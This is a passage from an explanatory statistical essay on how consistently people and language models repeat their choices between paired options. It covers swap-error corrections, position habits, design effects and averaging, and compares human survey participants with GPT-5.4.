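Clayton and colleagues rearrange this to recover the true share:

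true share = (observed share − τ) / (1 − 2τ)

With an agreement of 0.8, the correction changes an observed share of 60 percent to (0.60 − 0.113) / 0.775, or about 63 percent. The correction is larger for shares further from one half. It also multiplies the difference between two shares by about 1.29, so a gap of 10 points becomes 13.

Comparisons between groups can change more, because some groups make more mistakes than others. Suppose 62 percent of older people and 60 percent of younger people choose A, with an agreement of 0.9 in the older group and 0.7 in the younger. The corrected shares are 63 percent for older people and 66 percent for younger people, so A is actually more popular with the younger group. When Clayton and colleagues corrected thousands of group comparisons based on eight published surveys, about 5 percent of the differences changed sign.

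Sometimes the correction gives an impossible answer. If 95 percent of people choose A and agreement is 0.8, the corrected share is 108 percent. Under the model, mistakes should have kept the observed share below 89 percent even if everyone preferred A. Unless this result is a sampling accident, people make fewer mistakes on this question than on the ones used to estimate τ.

The correction is also inappropriate if the changed answers weren't mistakes. In Thurstone's model, a person's valuations vary from one occasion to the next, and each choice correctly reflects the valuation at the time. Clayton and colleagues accept that their correction is inappropriate for such a respondent. They doubt that people in surveys like theirs fit this model, partly because people's choices often violate expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. This is weak evidence, since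 a person with varying valuations could also violate the theory. A forecaster may also prefer the uncorrected 60 percent if people will make as many mistakes in the real choice as in the survey.

### What the model assumes

The conversion from agreement to τ requires mistakes to be independent, so that making one the first time doesn't affect the chance of making one the second time. Memory can violate this assumption. The example respondent from the previous section, who picks the favourite 80 percent of the time, has an agreement of 0.68. If that respondent remembered and copied their first answer on three pairs out of eight, agreement would rise to 0.8. The formula would then put their swap error at 11 percent when it was really 20. (Clayton and colleagues had less reason to worry about this, since none of their 9,472 respondents reported noticing a repeated question.)

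A language model usually has no memory of the first query, but the same thing can mislead it both times. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model picked the same winner in 98.6 percent of 493 identical repeats, which implies a swap error of 0.7 percent. When the order of the two options was reversed, its choice changed on 8.8 percent of pairs, which implies a swap error of 4.6 percent. Identical repeats did not reveal most of the inconsistency because they kept the options in the same order.

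The model also assumes that the respondent's preference stays the same between the two times a question is asked. A person who never makes a mistake, but has changed their mind about a fifth of the pairs since they were asked last month, also scores 0.8. To distinguish this person from one who makes mistakes, an experimenter can ask each question twice in each session. Someone who has changed their mind will always agree with themselves within a session, but only 80 percent of the time between sessions. Someone who makes independent mistakes will score 0.8 both within and between sessions.

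### Three respondents who score 0.8

Even if answers are independent and preferences don't change, very different people can have a consistency rate of 0.8. Ann prefers one option in every pair but picks the other one by mistake 11 percent of the time, as in the swap-error model. Ben has firm preferences on 60 percent of the pairs, makes no mistakes on those, and flips a coin on the rest. His two answers match by chance on half of the coin-flip pairs, so his agreement is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. Cara has no preferences and picks the left-hand option 89 percent of the time. If the options are in the same positions both times, she picks left twice on 79 percent of the pairs and right twice on 1 percent, so her agreement is also 0.8.

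| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, sides fixed | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Agreement, sides swapped | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Matching answers that report a preference | 98% | 75% | 0% |
| Three answers all the same, sides fixed | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Four answers split 2–2, sides fixed | 6% | 15% | 6% |

The earlier conversions are right for Ann but misleading for Ben. His random-response rate is 0.4, almost twice the 0.225 that the formula gives. Even someone who knew all his preferences could predict only 80 percent of his answers, because he chooses at random when he has no preference. The corrected choice share also no longer measures how often he prefers an option. If Ben picks the cheaper option in 60 percent of all pairs, he prefers it in 40 percent, prefers the more expensive one in 20 percent and has no preference in the remaining 40 percent. The corrected share for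 the cheaper option would be 63 percent.

Swapping the sides reveals Cara's habit, because she now picks the same option twice only if she chooses left once and right once, which happens on 20 percent of the pairs. Some language models have behaved similarly. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports a run in which GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, chose the second of two film summaries 89 percent of the time. If position alone determined those choices, repeating them in the same order would have produced an agreement of about 0.8. The habit was unstable, since the model chose the first option 11 percent of the time in one run and 49 percent in another on the same day.

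*Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses the same reasoning to test for a habit of choosing by position. Independent mistakes alone can't bring expected agreement below 0.5, so if agreement falls well below 0.5 when the options swap places, the obvious cause is a position habit. The paper estimates that Gemma, one of Google's open models, followed the first position in about 88 percent of its choices.

A respondent with a rate above 0.5 can still have a position habit. Suppose a respondent has firm preferences on 80 percent of pairs and always picks the left-hand option on the rest. They score 1.0 if the sides stay fixed, but 0.8, the same as Ann, if the sides are swapped. Evidence suggests that language models behave somewhat like this. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that position matters mostly when the model values the two options almost equally. Abdel Haq and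 colleagues similarly found that reversing the order changed GPT-4o's reported probabilities by about 11 points on average when the model was at least 80 percent certain, and by 28 points when it was less than 60 percent certain.

An experimenter has to repeat comparisons in each order, as well as swap the order, to detect a habit that shows up only on close pairs. Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, makes a similar point about error rates. A respondent who never errs when the better text comes first, but errs 20 percent of the time when it comes second, has a swapped-order agreement of 0.8. So does one who errs 11 percent of the time in both positions. One comparison in each order can't distinguish these cases, so Li uses repeated comparisons to estimate an error rate for each position. The two rates were generally similar across six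 language models.

### Why three repeats are not enough

Swapping sides doesn't help to distinguish Ann from Ben, since neither cares about position. Asking them each question a third time doesn't help either. Three answers to a two-option question are either all the same or split 2–1. If they are all the same, all three comparisons between them agree, and if they split, only one comparison agrees. Let S be the share of pairs on which all three answers are the same. Then:

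average agreement = S + (1 − S)/3

If the average agreement is 0.8, S must be 0.7. The calculation requires no assumptions about how the respondent answers, so it applies to both Ann and Ben. Checking each separately gives the same result. Ann gives three right answers 69.9 percent of the time and three wrong ones 0.1 percent of the time, for a total of 70 percent. Ben gives three identical answers on all of his firm pairs and a quarter of the others, which is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7.

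If we ask about each pair four times, Ann's and Ben's answers split 2–2 at different rates. For Ann, each arrangement of two right and two wrong answers has probability τ²(1 − τ)² = 0.01. There are six arrangements, so she splits 2–2 on 6 percent of pairs. Four coin flips split 2–2 with probability 6/16, so Ben splits 2–2 on 37.5 percent of the pairs where he flips a coin, or 15 percent of all pairs.

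Ann and Ben are the two extremes. Any respondent who scores 0.8 and answers independently each time will split 2–2 on between 6 and 15 percent of pairs, depending on how unevenly their inconsistency is spread across them. For example, if about 73 percent of pairs are easy, someone who picks the favourite 95 percent of the time on easy pairs and 60 percent of the time on hard ones would score 0.8 and split 2–2 on about 10 percent of all pairs.

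The test needs a fair number of pairs. With 20 pairs, Ann would average 1.2 even splits and Ben 3, and chance could easily reverse their order. With 100 pairs, they would average 6 and 15. An experimenter who knew that the respondent was like either Ann or Ben could then guess Ben whenever there were at least ten even splits, and would be right more than 90 percent of the time for either type of respondent. The experimenter should also swap the sides during the test, because with fixed sides Cara produces exactly the same splits as Ann.

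Political scientists have debated a similar question about survey opinions. In 1964, Philip Converse proposed that some people have perfectly stable opinions on an issue while the rest answer at random, so the two kinds of answer that Ben gives would come from different people. Others replied that the questions measured real opinions with error, as in Ann's case. Hill and Kriesi (2001) examined the dispute in *Classification by Opinion-Changing Behavior*, using a Swiss survey that asked the same people four times in two years about speed limits, fuel taxes and other pollution policies. They also allowed for a group who changed their minds once and kept the new opinion. Their results supported parts of Converse's account and counted against the measurement-error explanation.

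The order of the four answers helps identify people who have changed their minds. A single lasting change can produce A, A, B, B but not A, B, A, B. Only a third of the even splits produced by coin flips show a single change, so a larger share suggests that some preferences changed.

Choice experiments also suggest that many people are more like Ben than Ann. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, report that people changed their answers almost exclusively on "hard" questions, where neither option was clearly better. Clayton and colleagues, however, found little sign that agreement depended on which two profiles people compared, and they use this to justify a single τ for a whole survey. But their result concerns averages over many people. If each person were certain about a different 60 percent of the pairs and flipped a coin on the rest, every pair could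 have an agreement of 0.8 even though every respondent was like Ben.

### How precise is an estimate of 0.8?

The standard error of an agreement rate, which measures how much the rate would typically vary by chance, is √(agreement × (1 − agreement) / number of repeated pairs). The intervals below use Wilson's method, which works better with few pairs than adding and subtracting two standard errors. The last column applies the swap-error formula to the two ends of each interval.

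| Repeated pairs | Standard error | 95% interval for agreement | Swap error implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.089 | 0.58 to 0.92 | 4% to 30% |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.71 to 0.87 | 7% to 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.77 to 0.82 | 10% to 13% |

Twenty pairs are enough to show that a respondent with a consistency rate of 0.8 isn't choosing at random, since random choices would match on 16 or more of the 20 pairs only about six times in 1,000. But 20 pairs give only a rough estimate of how often the respondent makes mistakes, and even 100 pairs leave a wide range. The estimate of τ also becomes less precise as agreement approaches 0.5, because a small change in agreement then implies a large change in τ.

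The table assumes that the repeated pairs are all different. This is easy to overlook with language models, because an experimenter can repeat ten pairs 100 times each with little effort. That design gives precise rates for those ten pairs but not for pairs in general. If a model behaved like Ben, the number of coin-flip pairs among the ten would vary by chance, and the standard error of the overall rate would stay near 0.08 however often the experimenter repeated them.

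### Is 0.8 good enough?

Even a precisely measured 0.8 can't serve as a pass mark, because the same respondent could score above or below it depending on how many close pairs the experimenter included. A more consistent respondent also isn't necessarily more useful. In Abdel Haq and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mini was much more consistent than GPT-4o, but its choices were slightly less correlated with people's choices (0.26 versus 0.28).

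Whether 0.8 is high enough also depends on how the answers will be used. If someone like Ann is choosing between two medical treatments, an 11 percent chance of recording the wrong one may be too high. Asking her three times and taking the majority answer would reduce that chance to 3.5 percent, and asking five times would reduce it to about 1 percent. Asking Ben three or five times would also produce a majority answer on every pair, including the 40 percent on which he has no preference.

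## How are rates averaged over respondents, and how can people be compared with a model?

The rates so far are for single respondents, but most published rates are for groups. Suppose Dora gives the same answer twice on 9 of 10 repeated pairs, and Evan does so on 45 of 90. The average of their two rates is (0.90 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.70. If a researcher pools their answers instead, 54 of 100 pairs match, and the rate is 0.54.

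Both figures are correct, but the first describes the average respondent and the second describes the average repeated pair, which gives Evan nine times as much weight as Dora. The two methods agree when everyone answers the same number of repeated pairs. They can mislead when that number is related to consistency. For example, people who get bored may answer carelessly and also quit early. Pooling gives them less weight, which makes people look more consistent than they are. Averaging has its own drawback, because it gives Dora's rate as much weight as Evan's even though hers comes from only ten pairs and has a standard error of 0.09.

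Researchers may also weight respondents to match a population. In their life-story experiment, Abdel Haq and colleagues recruited people online and ended up with too few older Americans. People over 52 made up 23 percent of participants but 42 percent of US adults, so the researchers gave their answers more weight. Weighting makes results less precise. Of the 2,907 weighted participants, 21 had weights more than ten times the average, so they account for at least 7 percent of the total weight.

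Averages of ratios need care because they can differ from the ratio of the averages. Park and colleagues divide the accuracy of their AI simulations by people's own consistency. For personality traits, the best simulation's correlation with people's answers was 0.86, and people's correlation with their own answers two weeks later was 0.95. Dividing 0.86 by 0.95 gives 0.91, but the paper's normalised score is 1.00. This is probably because the researchers calculated a ratio for each person and then averaged the ratios, so a few people with very low consistency produced very large ratios that raised the average.

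### What a group mean can hide

A mean repeat agreement of 0.8 could come from a population in which everyone has a rate of 0.8. It could also come from one in which 60 percent of people are perfectly consistent, with a rate of 1, and 40 percent guess, with a rate of 0.5, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

Repeating several pairs per person reveals the difference. If matches on different pairs are independent, about 1 percent of people in the first population would match on all of 20 repeated pairs, compared with 60 percent in the second. Even with two repeated pairs, 4 percent of people in the first population would change both answers, compared with 10 percent in the second.

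With one repeated pair per person, the populations look alike because 80 percent of people match in each. Abdel Haq and colleagues used this design. Each person's rate can only be 0 or 1, so we learn very little about that person. In the second population, a quarter of the people who matched would be guessers who matched by chance. The group mean can still be precise, with a standard error of about one percentage point for 2,051 people.

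### Counting people instead of answers

A researcher who repeats 20 pairs with each of 100 people has 2,000 repeated pairs, but they may carry much less information than 2,000 independent ones. If Dora is consistent on one pair, she is probably consistent on the next, so her later pairs partly repeat what the first one showed. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction, which the statistician Leslie Kish called the design effect:

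design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of repeated pairs per person, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of total variation that comes from differences between people. Dividing the number of pairs by the design effect gives the number of independent pairs that would be equally informative.

If everyone has a rate of 0.8, ρ is 0 and all 2,000 pairs count as independent observations. In the population of consistent people and guessers, ρ is 0.375, so the design effect is 1 + 0.375 × 19 = 8.1. The 2,000 pairs are equivalent to about 246 independent ones, and the standard error of the mean is 0.026 instead of 0.009. Asking 2,000 people one repeated pair each would give a standard error of 0.009 in either population. For a fixed number of answers, this design gives the most precise estimate of the group mean but the least precise estimate of each person's rate.

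Answers can also cluster by question. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery and excessive agreement in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses using the same 350 prompts across eight versions of the model and three sets of safety instructions. The intraclass correlation by prompt was only 0.171, but with about 25 responses per prompt the design effect was 5.15, so the responses carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. The paper's confidence intervals should therefore have been about 2.3 times as wide. The main effects kept their direction when the researchers redid the test prompt by prompt.

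### Who gets left out?

Researchers often remove participants who don't seem to be paying attention. If 10 percent of a sample guess and everyone else has a rate of 0.8, the mean is 0.77, and removing the guessers raises it to 0.8. In the population of 60 percent consistent people and 40 percent guessers, removing all the guessers would raise the mean from 0.8 to 1.0.

Abdel Haq and colleagues removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on any pair of stories or failed checks for AI-generated answers. One check was an instruction, given early in the survey, on how to answer a question that appeared much later. Of the 3,746 people who completed the first survey, 3,050 passed, and of the 2,441 who returned for the second, 2,162 passed again. The 74 percent agreement therefore describes people who read at a reasonable speed, passed the checks twice and came back after four weeks. If everyone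 removed had been guessing, and had been as likely to return as the others, including them would have lowered the rate to about 68 percent. That is close to a worst case, since some fast readers surely had preferences.

These filters at least don't use the repeated answers. Removing people for changing their answers would automatically raise the consistency rate, to 100 percent if each person had only one repeated pair.

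Researchers who want to know whether people have stable preferences have good reason to exclude respondents who didn't read the options. But if they want to know how reliable ordinary survey answers are, they should keep these respondents, because ordinary surveys include inattentive people too.

### Stable groups and changeable people

A group's choices can stay nearly the same while many of its members change theirs. In *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023), Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues analysed an experiment in which 142 people in Berlin chose between two lotteries in each of 91 pairs. Prizes and losses were at most 100 monetary units, and participants knew that one lottery, picked at random, would be played for real. About two weeks later they faced the same 91 pairs in reverse order, with the two lotteries in each pair switched to the other side.

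The more popular lottery changed in only 4 of the 91 pairs, and in those four the two lotteries had fairly similar expected values. But the average person switched on just over 29 percent of the pairs, which is a repeat agreement of about 0.71. In 48 pairs, more than 30 percent of people switched.

The share of people who choose each option can stay the same while individuals change their choices, because switches in opposite directions cancel. If 60 out of 100 people choose lottery A over lottery B, and 20 of them later switch to B while 20 others switch to A, 60 people still choose A even though 40 have switched. The result is reliable enough for a pollster who only needs to know A's share, but not for someone who wants to give each person the lottery they prefer.

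Kovalenko and colleagues tried to predict the amount of switching from the group's choices alone. If a share p of the group chooses A, and each person independently chooses A with that same probability each time, then:

expected share who switch = 2p(1 − p)

This is one minus a single respondent's repeat agreement, with the share of the group choosing an option in place of the respondent's own probability of choosing it. It predicts that 18 percent of people will switch when the group splits 90 to 10, and 50 percent when it splits evenly. The prediction matched the data fairly well without any fitting, but it was too high for the pairs that divided the group most.

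The formula overestimates switching when people have lasting disagreements. If 60 percent of people always choose A and 40 percent always choose B, the formula predicts that 48 percent will switch, but nobody does. The researchers improved the fit by dividing participants into two groups. The larger group, 103 people, chose the more popular lottery 76 percent of the time, and the other 39 people did so 61 percent of the time. They call the smaller group "contrarian", which is misleading because its members still agreed with the majority more often than not.

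Kovalenko and colleagues see the formula's success as support for their view that choice is inherently random. But the formula would work equally well if everyone preferred the same lottery and sometimes picked the other by mistake.

Consistency can also disappear on the way from individuals to the group. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, showed that majority votes can go round in a circle even when every voter has a perfectly orderly ranking. Three voters are enough:

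| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose that, of three voters, voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, so the group has no ranking. If the voters never change their minds, repeated votes will always give the same results, and the group's repeat agreement will be 1.0. A researcher who pooled these votes and found the cycle would be wrong to conclude that any voter was inconsistent. The same caution applies to answers pooled from different prompts to a language model.

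### What counts as one respondent when the respondent is a model?

The number of respondents is usually obvious in a study of people, but in a study of language models a researcher could count each model, prompt, persona (a description of the person the model should answer as) or sampled answer as a respondent. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, argues that the right unit depends on what the researcher is comparing. It is the model in a comparison of models, the prompt in a study of how wording affects one model, and the separate session in a test of whether one model repeats its answers.

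A single sampled answer is the least plausible candidate for a model's equivalent of a respondent. Suppose a model picks A with probability 0.7 for a given prompt. A researcher who queries it 1,000 times will get about 700 As and 300 Bs, as might a survey of 1,000 people. Two of the model's answers will agree 58 percent of the time, whether the researcher treats them as coming from two people or from one person asked twice. Among real people with lasting differences, agreement with oneself is higher than *between-respondent agreement*, the share of pairs on which two different respondents pick the same option. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) accepts that fresh queries may be independent draws from one model's distribution of answers, but points out that they aren't independent in the way different people's answers are. Treating them as people makes the sample look much larger than it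 is.

If each model counts as one respondent, a data set with many choices can still have a small sample. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) collected 366,120 forced choices from eight models. That is plenty for describing those eight, but a claim about language models in general would rest on a sample of eight. According to *GYROval*, standard methods for clustered data tend to understate uncertainty when there are few clusters, and with 11 to 20 models, tests that should give false positives 5 percent of the time give them 8 to 12 percent of the time. Lin doubts that any single number of clusters is always enough and recommends that researchers with very few models only describe the ones they tested.

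Counting prompts as respondents lets researchers test whether a model's choice survives a change of wording. The study of eight models presented each choice in five versions, and the models picked the same option in all five between 57 and 69 percent of the time. With only two options, at least three of the five answers must agree, even if a model chooses at random. The paper nevertheless cites this agreement, which it reports in every case, as evidence of "stable majority preferences".

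Personas are more like people, because different personas can have different preferences and a researcher can ask each one twice. But a persona's consistency may be poor evidence of how the person it represents would answer. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, gave three models the age, sex, education, income, religion and party of 340 Americans and asked them to predict each person's answers to two survey questions about vaccines. Over ten runs at a low temperature, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave nearly identical answers each time, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.97 to 0.98. But the three models' agreement with the real respondents was 0.14 to 0.43, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

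The two models erred in opposite directions. Seventy percent of the respondents agreed that vaccines are safe, and 4 percent disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34 percent would disagree. Claude would have given similar answers if the queries were repeated, so repetition would not have revealed its error.

Models simulate people more accurately when given richer descriptions of them. Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 simulate their participants. Its accuracy on other survey questions rose from 60.4 to 72.8 percent when it was given interviews and survey answers instead of demographic facts. This was still below 79.5 percent, the rate at which participants repeated their own answers.

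The same study also tested whether a persona acts as a separate respondent. Simulations that had only demographic facts agreed with a generic simulation of no particular person 75 percent of the time, but with the person they represented only 61 percent of the time. Answers from a thousand such personas are therefore closer to a thousand answers from one model than to answers from a thousand people. Simulations that also had interviews and surveys agreed more with the person they represented (73 percent) than with the generic simulation (64 percent).

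### People and GPT-5.4 choose between lives

Abdel Haq and colleagues made an unusually direct comparison by giving people and a model the same choices and repeating some of them for both. They used 28 fictional life stories of three to five paragraphs each. The paper's example, which participants did not see, is about a folk musician who tours with her brothers, never marries, collects cowboy boots and dies of meningitis. For each choice, the researchers paired two stories and randomly varied details such as income and age at death, which ranged from 60 to 90. In some pairs, one story also mentioned hardship at work or good health. They then asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?"

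Participants made six choices in the first survey, typically taking a little over two minutes on each. Those who returned for the second survey, about four weeks later, made six more, one of which was a repeat. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, received the same choices one at a time, with instructions to answer as an adult American. In one condition it had to answer immediately with a single letter, and in the other it could reason first. The model received each repeated choice as a new query.

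The paper reports mainly correlations. The table converts them into percentages of matching choices.

| | People | GPT-5.4, immediate answer | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with own earlier choice | 74% | 92% | 94% |
| Agreement with another person | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| Estimated random-response rate | 30% | 9% | 6% |
| Lean towards the first story (people = 1) | 1.00 | −5.15 | 1.68 |

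According to the second row, GPT-5.4's answers predict which life a stranger would choose better than another person's answers do. But this lead is less certain than the number of comparisons suggests. The researchers compared 7,126 pairs of answers by different people, which would give the correlation between people a standard error of about 0.012 if the comparisons were independent. However, the same people appear in several comparisons, and some count for much more than others. When the researchers repeatedly resampled people rather than individual answers, the standard error was 0.043.

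### Separating noise from disagreement

Two people may choose different lives because they want different things or because one of them answered at random. Abdel Haq and colleagues separate these causes with the random-response model from the previous section. From people's test-retest correlation of 0.489, they estimate a random-response rate of 30 percent.

The correlation between two different people's choices was lower, at 0.217. In the model, random answers weaken this correlation exactly as much as they weaken a person's correlation with themselves, since in both cases neither answer may be random. The rest of the gap must come from real disagreement. Dividing removes the noise:

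correlation between real preferences = 0.217 / 0.489 = 0.44

This means that if nobody answered at random, two people would agree on 72 percent of pairs and disagree on 28 percent. Random answers raise the disagreement to the observed 39 percent. The researchers also estimate that, on an average pair, 80 percent of people really prefer one life and 20 percent the other, but random answers make the split look like 71 to 29. This estimate assumes that the split varies from pair to pair according to a particular family of bell- or U-shaped curves.

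These figures explain how GPT-5.4 can predict a person's answers better than another person does. Someone who always chose the life that most people really prefer would match a randomly chosen person's answer 71 percent of the time. Another person matches less often because they have minority tastes on some pairs and answer at random on others. GPT-5.4 can do better than that by following the majority fairly reliably, without any information about the particular person.

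The researchers estimate that the language model identifies the majority's preference in 86 percent of pairs when it answers immediately and 92 percent after reasoning. They assume that it guesses on the remaining pairs and is right half the time, so its favourite would match the majority's on 93 and 96 percent of pairs. The standard errors on the 86 and 92 percent estimates are about 12 points, and the data are compatible with the model identifying the majority's preference every time.

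The main weakness of this decomposition is that it assumes everyone answers at random equally often. The researchers couldn't check this because they repeated only one pair per person. If instead 49 percent of people never answered at random and 51 percent always did, the test-retest correlation would still be 0.489, but the average random-response rate would be 51 percent instead of 30. The correlation between real preferences would become 0.217 / 0.489² = 0.91, and people with real preferences would disagree on about 5 percent of pairs instead of 28. The truth is probably between these extremes, but the same data could come from a country divided about what makes a good life or from one that largely agrees but has many careless survey-takers.

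The model also counts people who sincerely changed their minds during the four weeks as having answered at random.

### Does the model have firmer preferences?

GPT-5.4's self-agreement rate is about 20 points higher than people's, but the two rates measure different things. People had four weeks to change their minds, fall ill, get a new job or forget how they had weighed the stories, while the model was the same version both times. Asking people again immediately would remove the four-week gap but would let them remember their answers.

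The model's rate also depends on the temperature, which the researchers left at its default of 1. At 0, its immediate answers would have agreed nearly every time, but it would still have favoured the same life. It would be odd to treat that higher rate as a sign of more stable preferences.

Some of the agreement may come from the order of the stories. People slightly favoured the story they saw first. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, it favoured the second story, about five times as strongly as people favoured the first. When it could reason, it favoured the first story. A preference for one life over another shouldn't reverse in this way. The repeated choices apparently kept the stories in the same order, so favouring either position would have made the answers more consistent. Repeating the choices with the stories swapped would show how much of the 92 percent agreement remains.

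GPT-5.4 was also answering a different question, because it was told to choose as an adult American, while people chose a life for themselves. A confident guess about what Americans like can be very repeatable. For example, someone asked whether most people prefer beaches to swamps will say beaches every time.

The model became less consistent when the researchers made its role more specific by adding each participant's age, sex, marital status and number of children to the prompt, and then their answers to eight questions about attitudes to subjects such as money, risk and long life. With all of this information, consistency fell from 94 to 85 percent when the model reasoned before answering, and from 92 to 90 percent when it answered immediately. Its agreement with people barely changed in either case. A description of somebody else should not change how firmly GPT-5.4 holds its own preferences,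 so the 94 percent measures how repeatable its answers are under one particular prompt.

It would be fairer to compare the model's rate with the rates of individual people, and not just with their average. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) does this for questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. It compares each model's consistency across alternate forms of a test with the spread among people, and treats a model as unusual only if it falls outside the normal human range. Most models fell within that range, but two small versions of Google's Gemma fell below it on the racism test.

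Abdel Haq and colleagues' data don't allow such a comparison, because each person repeated only one choice. If every participant had a rate of 0.74, GPT-5.4 would be more consistent than all of them. If about half were perfectly consistent and the rest guessed, about half would be more consistent than GPT-5.4.

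## How consistent are people?

In most experiments, people who face the same two options again pick the same one roughly 70 to 80 percent of the time. This is true of choices between small gambles, invented political candidates, and patients who need a kidney. The rate is much higher when one option is better in nearly every way. It seems to depend little on whether the second choice comes a minute or a week after the first.

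### Choices between gambles

In the first of two experiments by Spicer and colleagues, the two gambles in each pair offered the same three prizes, drawn from −£1, £1, £3 and £5, but with different chances. In an invented example, one gamble might offer £1, £3 and £5 with chances of 1, 5 and 2 in 8, and the other might offer them with chances of 3, 1 and 4 in 8. Both are worth £3.25 on average. At the end, the computer picked one of each participant's 200 choices and played it for real money, which gave people a reason to choose the gamble they wanted every time. The 155 participants who passed the attention test agreed with themselves in 80.7 percent of comparisons over the 47 pairs in which neither gamble was plainly better.

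The order of the questions might have caused some of the changed choices. A £3 prize may seem large after a run of £1 prizes and small after a run of £5 ones. Most experimenters shuffle their questions, so a repeated question usually follows different ones the second time. Spicer and colleagues tested this by asking the questions in four blocks, using two fixed orders in the sequence ABAB. People were no more consistent between blocks with the same order than between blocks with different orders. However, blocks with the same order were always two blocks apart, and agreement falls as blocks get further apart, which could have hidden a benefit from matching the order.

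The second experiment solved this problem by also using the sequences AABB and ABBA. Twenty-eight people answered 72 pairs of more varied gambles 12 times each, in three sessions on different days within a week. Order again made no difference. Overall agreement was 76.0 percent, lower than in the first experiment. The researchers think this is because more of the comparisons spanned long gaps.

Wilcox (2024), in *Conditional Independence in a Binary Choice Experiment*, tested only whether the immediately preceding choice affects the next one. 204 people chose twice from the same 12 pairs of lotteries, fifty questions apart. Each pair appeared once after a question on which most people take the riskier lottery and once after a question on which most people take the safer one. The earlier choice had no detectable effect on the later one. Wilcox notes that this result is an average, so people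 who tend to repeat their last kind of choice could cancel out people who tend to alternate. Still, both researchers' results suggest that the order of the questions causes little of the inconsistency.

Other lottery experiments have found both higher and lower rates. People changed about 32 percent of repeated choices in Camerer (1989), 27 percent in Starmer and Sugden (1989), 25 percent in Hey and Orme (1994) and 21 percent in Ballinger and Wilcox (1997), which means 68 to 79 percent of their choices stayed the same. In *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, Hey (2001) asked the same questions five times and found 89.8 percent agreement between consecutive rounds.

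The shorter gap between Hey's rounds can explain only a small part of this high rate. In the first experiment by Spicer and colleagues, each additional block between two choices lowered agreement by about three percentage points. Their six comparisons were between blocks that were 1.67 apart on average, so using only neighbouring blocks would have raised agreement from 80.7 to roughly 82 or 83 percent. Most of the nine-point difference must have other causes, such as the larger set of gambles, the extra round of practice or the people who took part.

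### What changes with practice?

People became more consistent as they repeated the gambles, in both of Spicer and colleagues' experiments and in Hey's. One explanation is that people have a fixed preference for one gamble in each pair and make fewer mistakes with practice. If so, and if they want to win as much money as possible, they should choose the gamble with the higher expected value more often in later rounds.

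In the first experiment, the share of choices that followed expected value fell by about 1.7 points per block, and it fell for 88 percent of participants. People increasingly followed a simple rule, choosing the gamble with the smaller chance of the lowest prize. The share of choices that fit this rule rose by about 2.2 points per block. In the second experiment, the gambles in a pair no longer shared the same prizes, and people increasingly chose the one whose worst outcome was less bad. This change was only about 0.3 points per block, and the share of choices that followed expected value stayed about the same.

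Many people dislike risk, so they may reasonably choose an option with a lower expected value. Spicer and colleagues therefore also fitted a curve for each participant to describe how much that person valued larger prizes. The resulting *expected utility* rule matched more choices than any other rule they tried, but the match did not clearly improve as people gained practice.

It is therefore unclear whether the later, more consistent choices are better evidence of what people want. Spicer and colleagues suggest that people may have preferred the safer gambles all along and become better at picking them out, or that they may have adopted a simple rule to save effort. If they adopted a rule, a researcher who discarded the early answers as noise would lose the ones people had thought about most. The shift towards safety also isn't universal, since Wilcox's participants chose the riskier lottery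 almost exactly as often the second time as the first.

Hey found that the noise in choices faded with repetition for some participants but remained high for the rest, whose underlying preferences were still difficult to identify after five rounds.

### Choices between candidates, policies and other profiles

Gambles have only a few numbers to compare, but each option in a conjoint survey is a *profile*, a list of features such as a candidate's party, experience and policies. The researcher assigns these features at random. Clayton and colleagues repeated eight published conjoint experiments, on topics including housing developments, climate agreements, immigrants and political candidates. They assigned each of 3,289 Americans to two of the eight. In each experiment, people made five choices and then repeated the first one with the two profiles on swapped sides.

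Repeat agreement ranged from 73.0 to 80.7 percent across the eight experiments and averaged 77 percent, which implies a swap error of about 13 percent. This agreement is low for choices made only moments apart. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main explanation, since the researchers dropped everyone who failed an attention check.

A habit of choosing one side doesn't explain the low rates either. In two of three further surveys by Clayton and colleagues, agreement was slightly lower when the profiles stayed in place than when they swapped sides.

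The researchers then tested whether people are just as inconsistent when they answer ordinary survey questions. They asked people to choose between candidates and also asked them three ordinary questions about some of the candidates' features. For example, they asked whether today's economic problems need a strong government or whether the free market can handle them. About a week later, the same people answered everything again. They repeated 79.5 percent of their choices between candidates, compared with 86.7 to 97.4 percent of their answers to the ordinary questions.

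So people can have fairly firm views on each issue and still waver when a choice sets one issue against another. Someone may always favour the free market and affirmative action, but have no settled view about which matters more when no candidate offers both. Clayton and colleagues also attribute the lower rate to the complexity of the choice. Another possible reason is that people can answer a question about their party by recalling what they call themselves, without making a new judgment.

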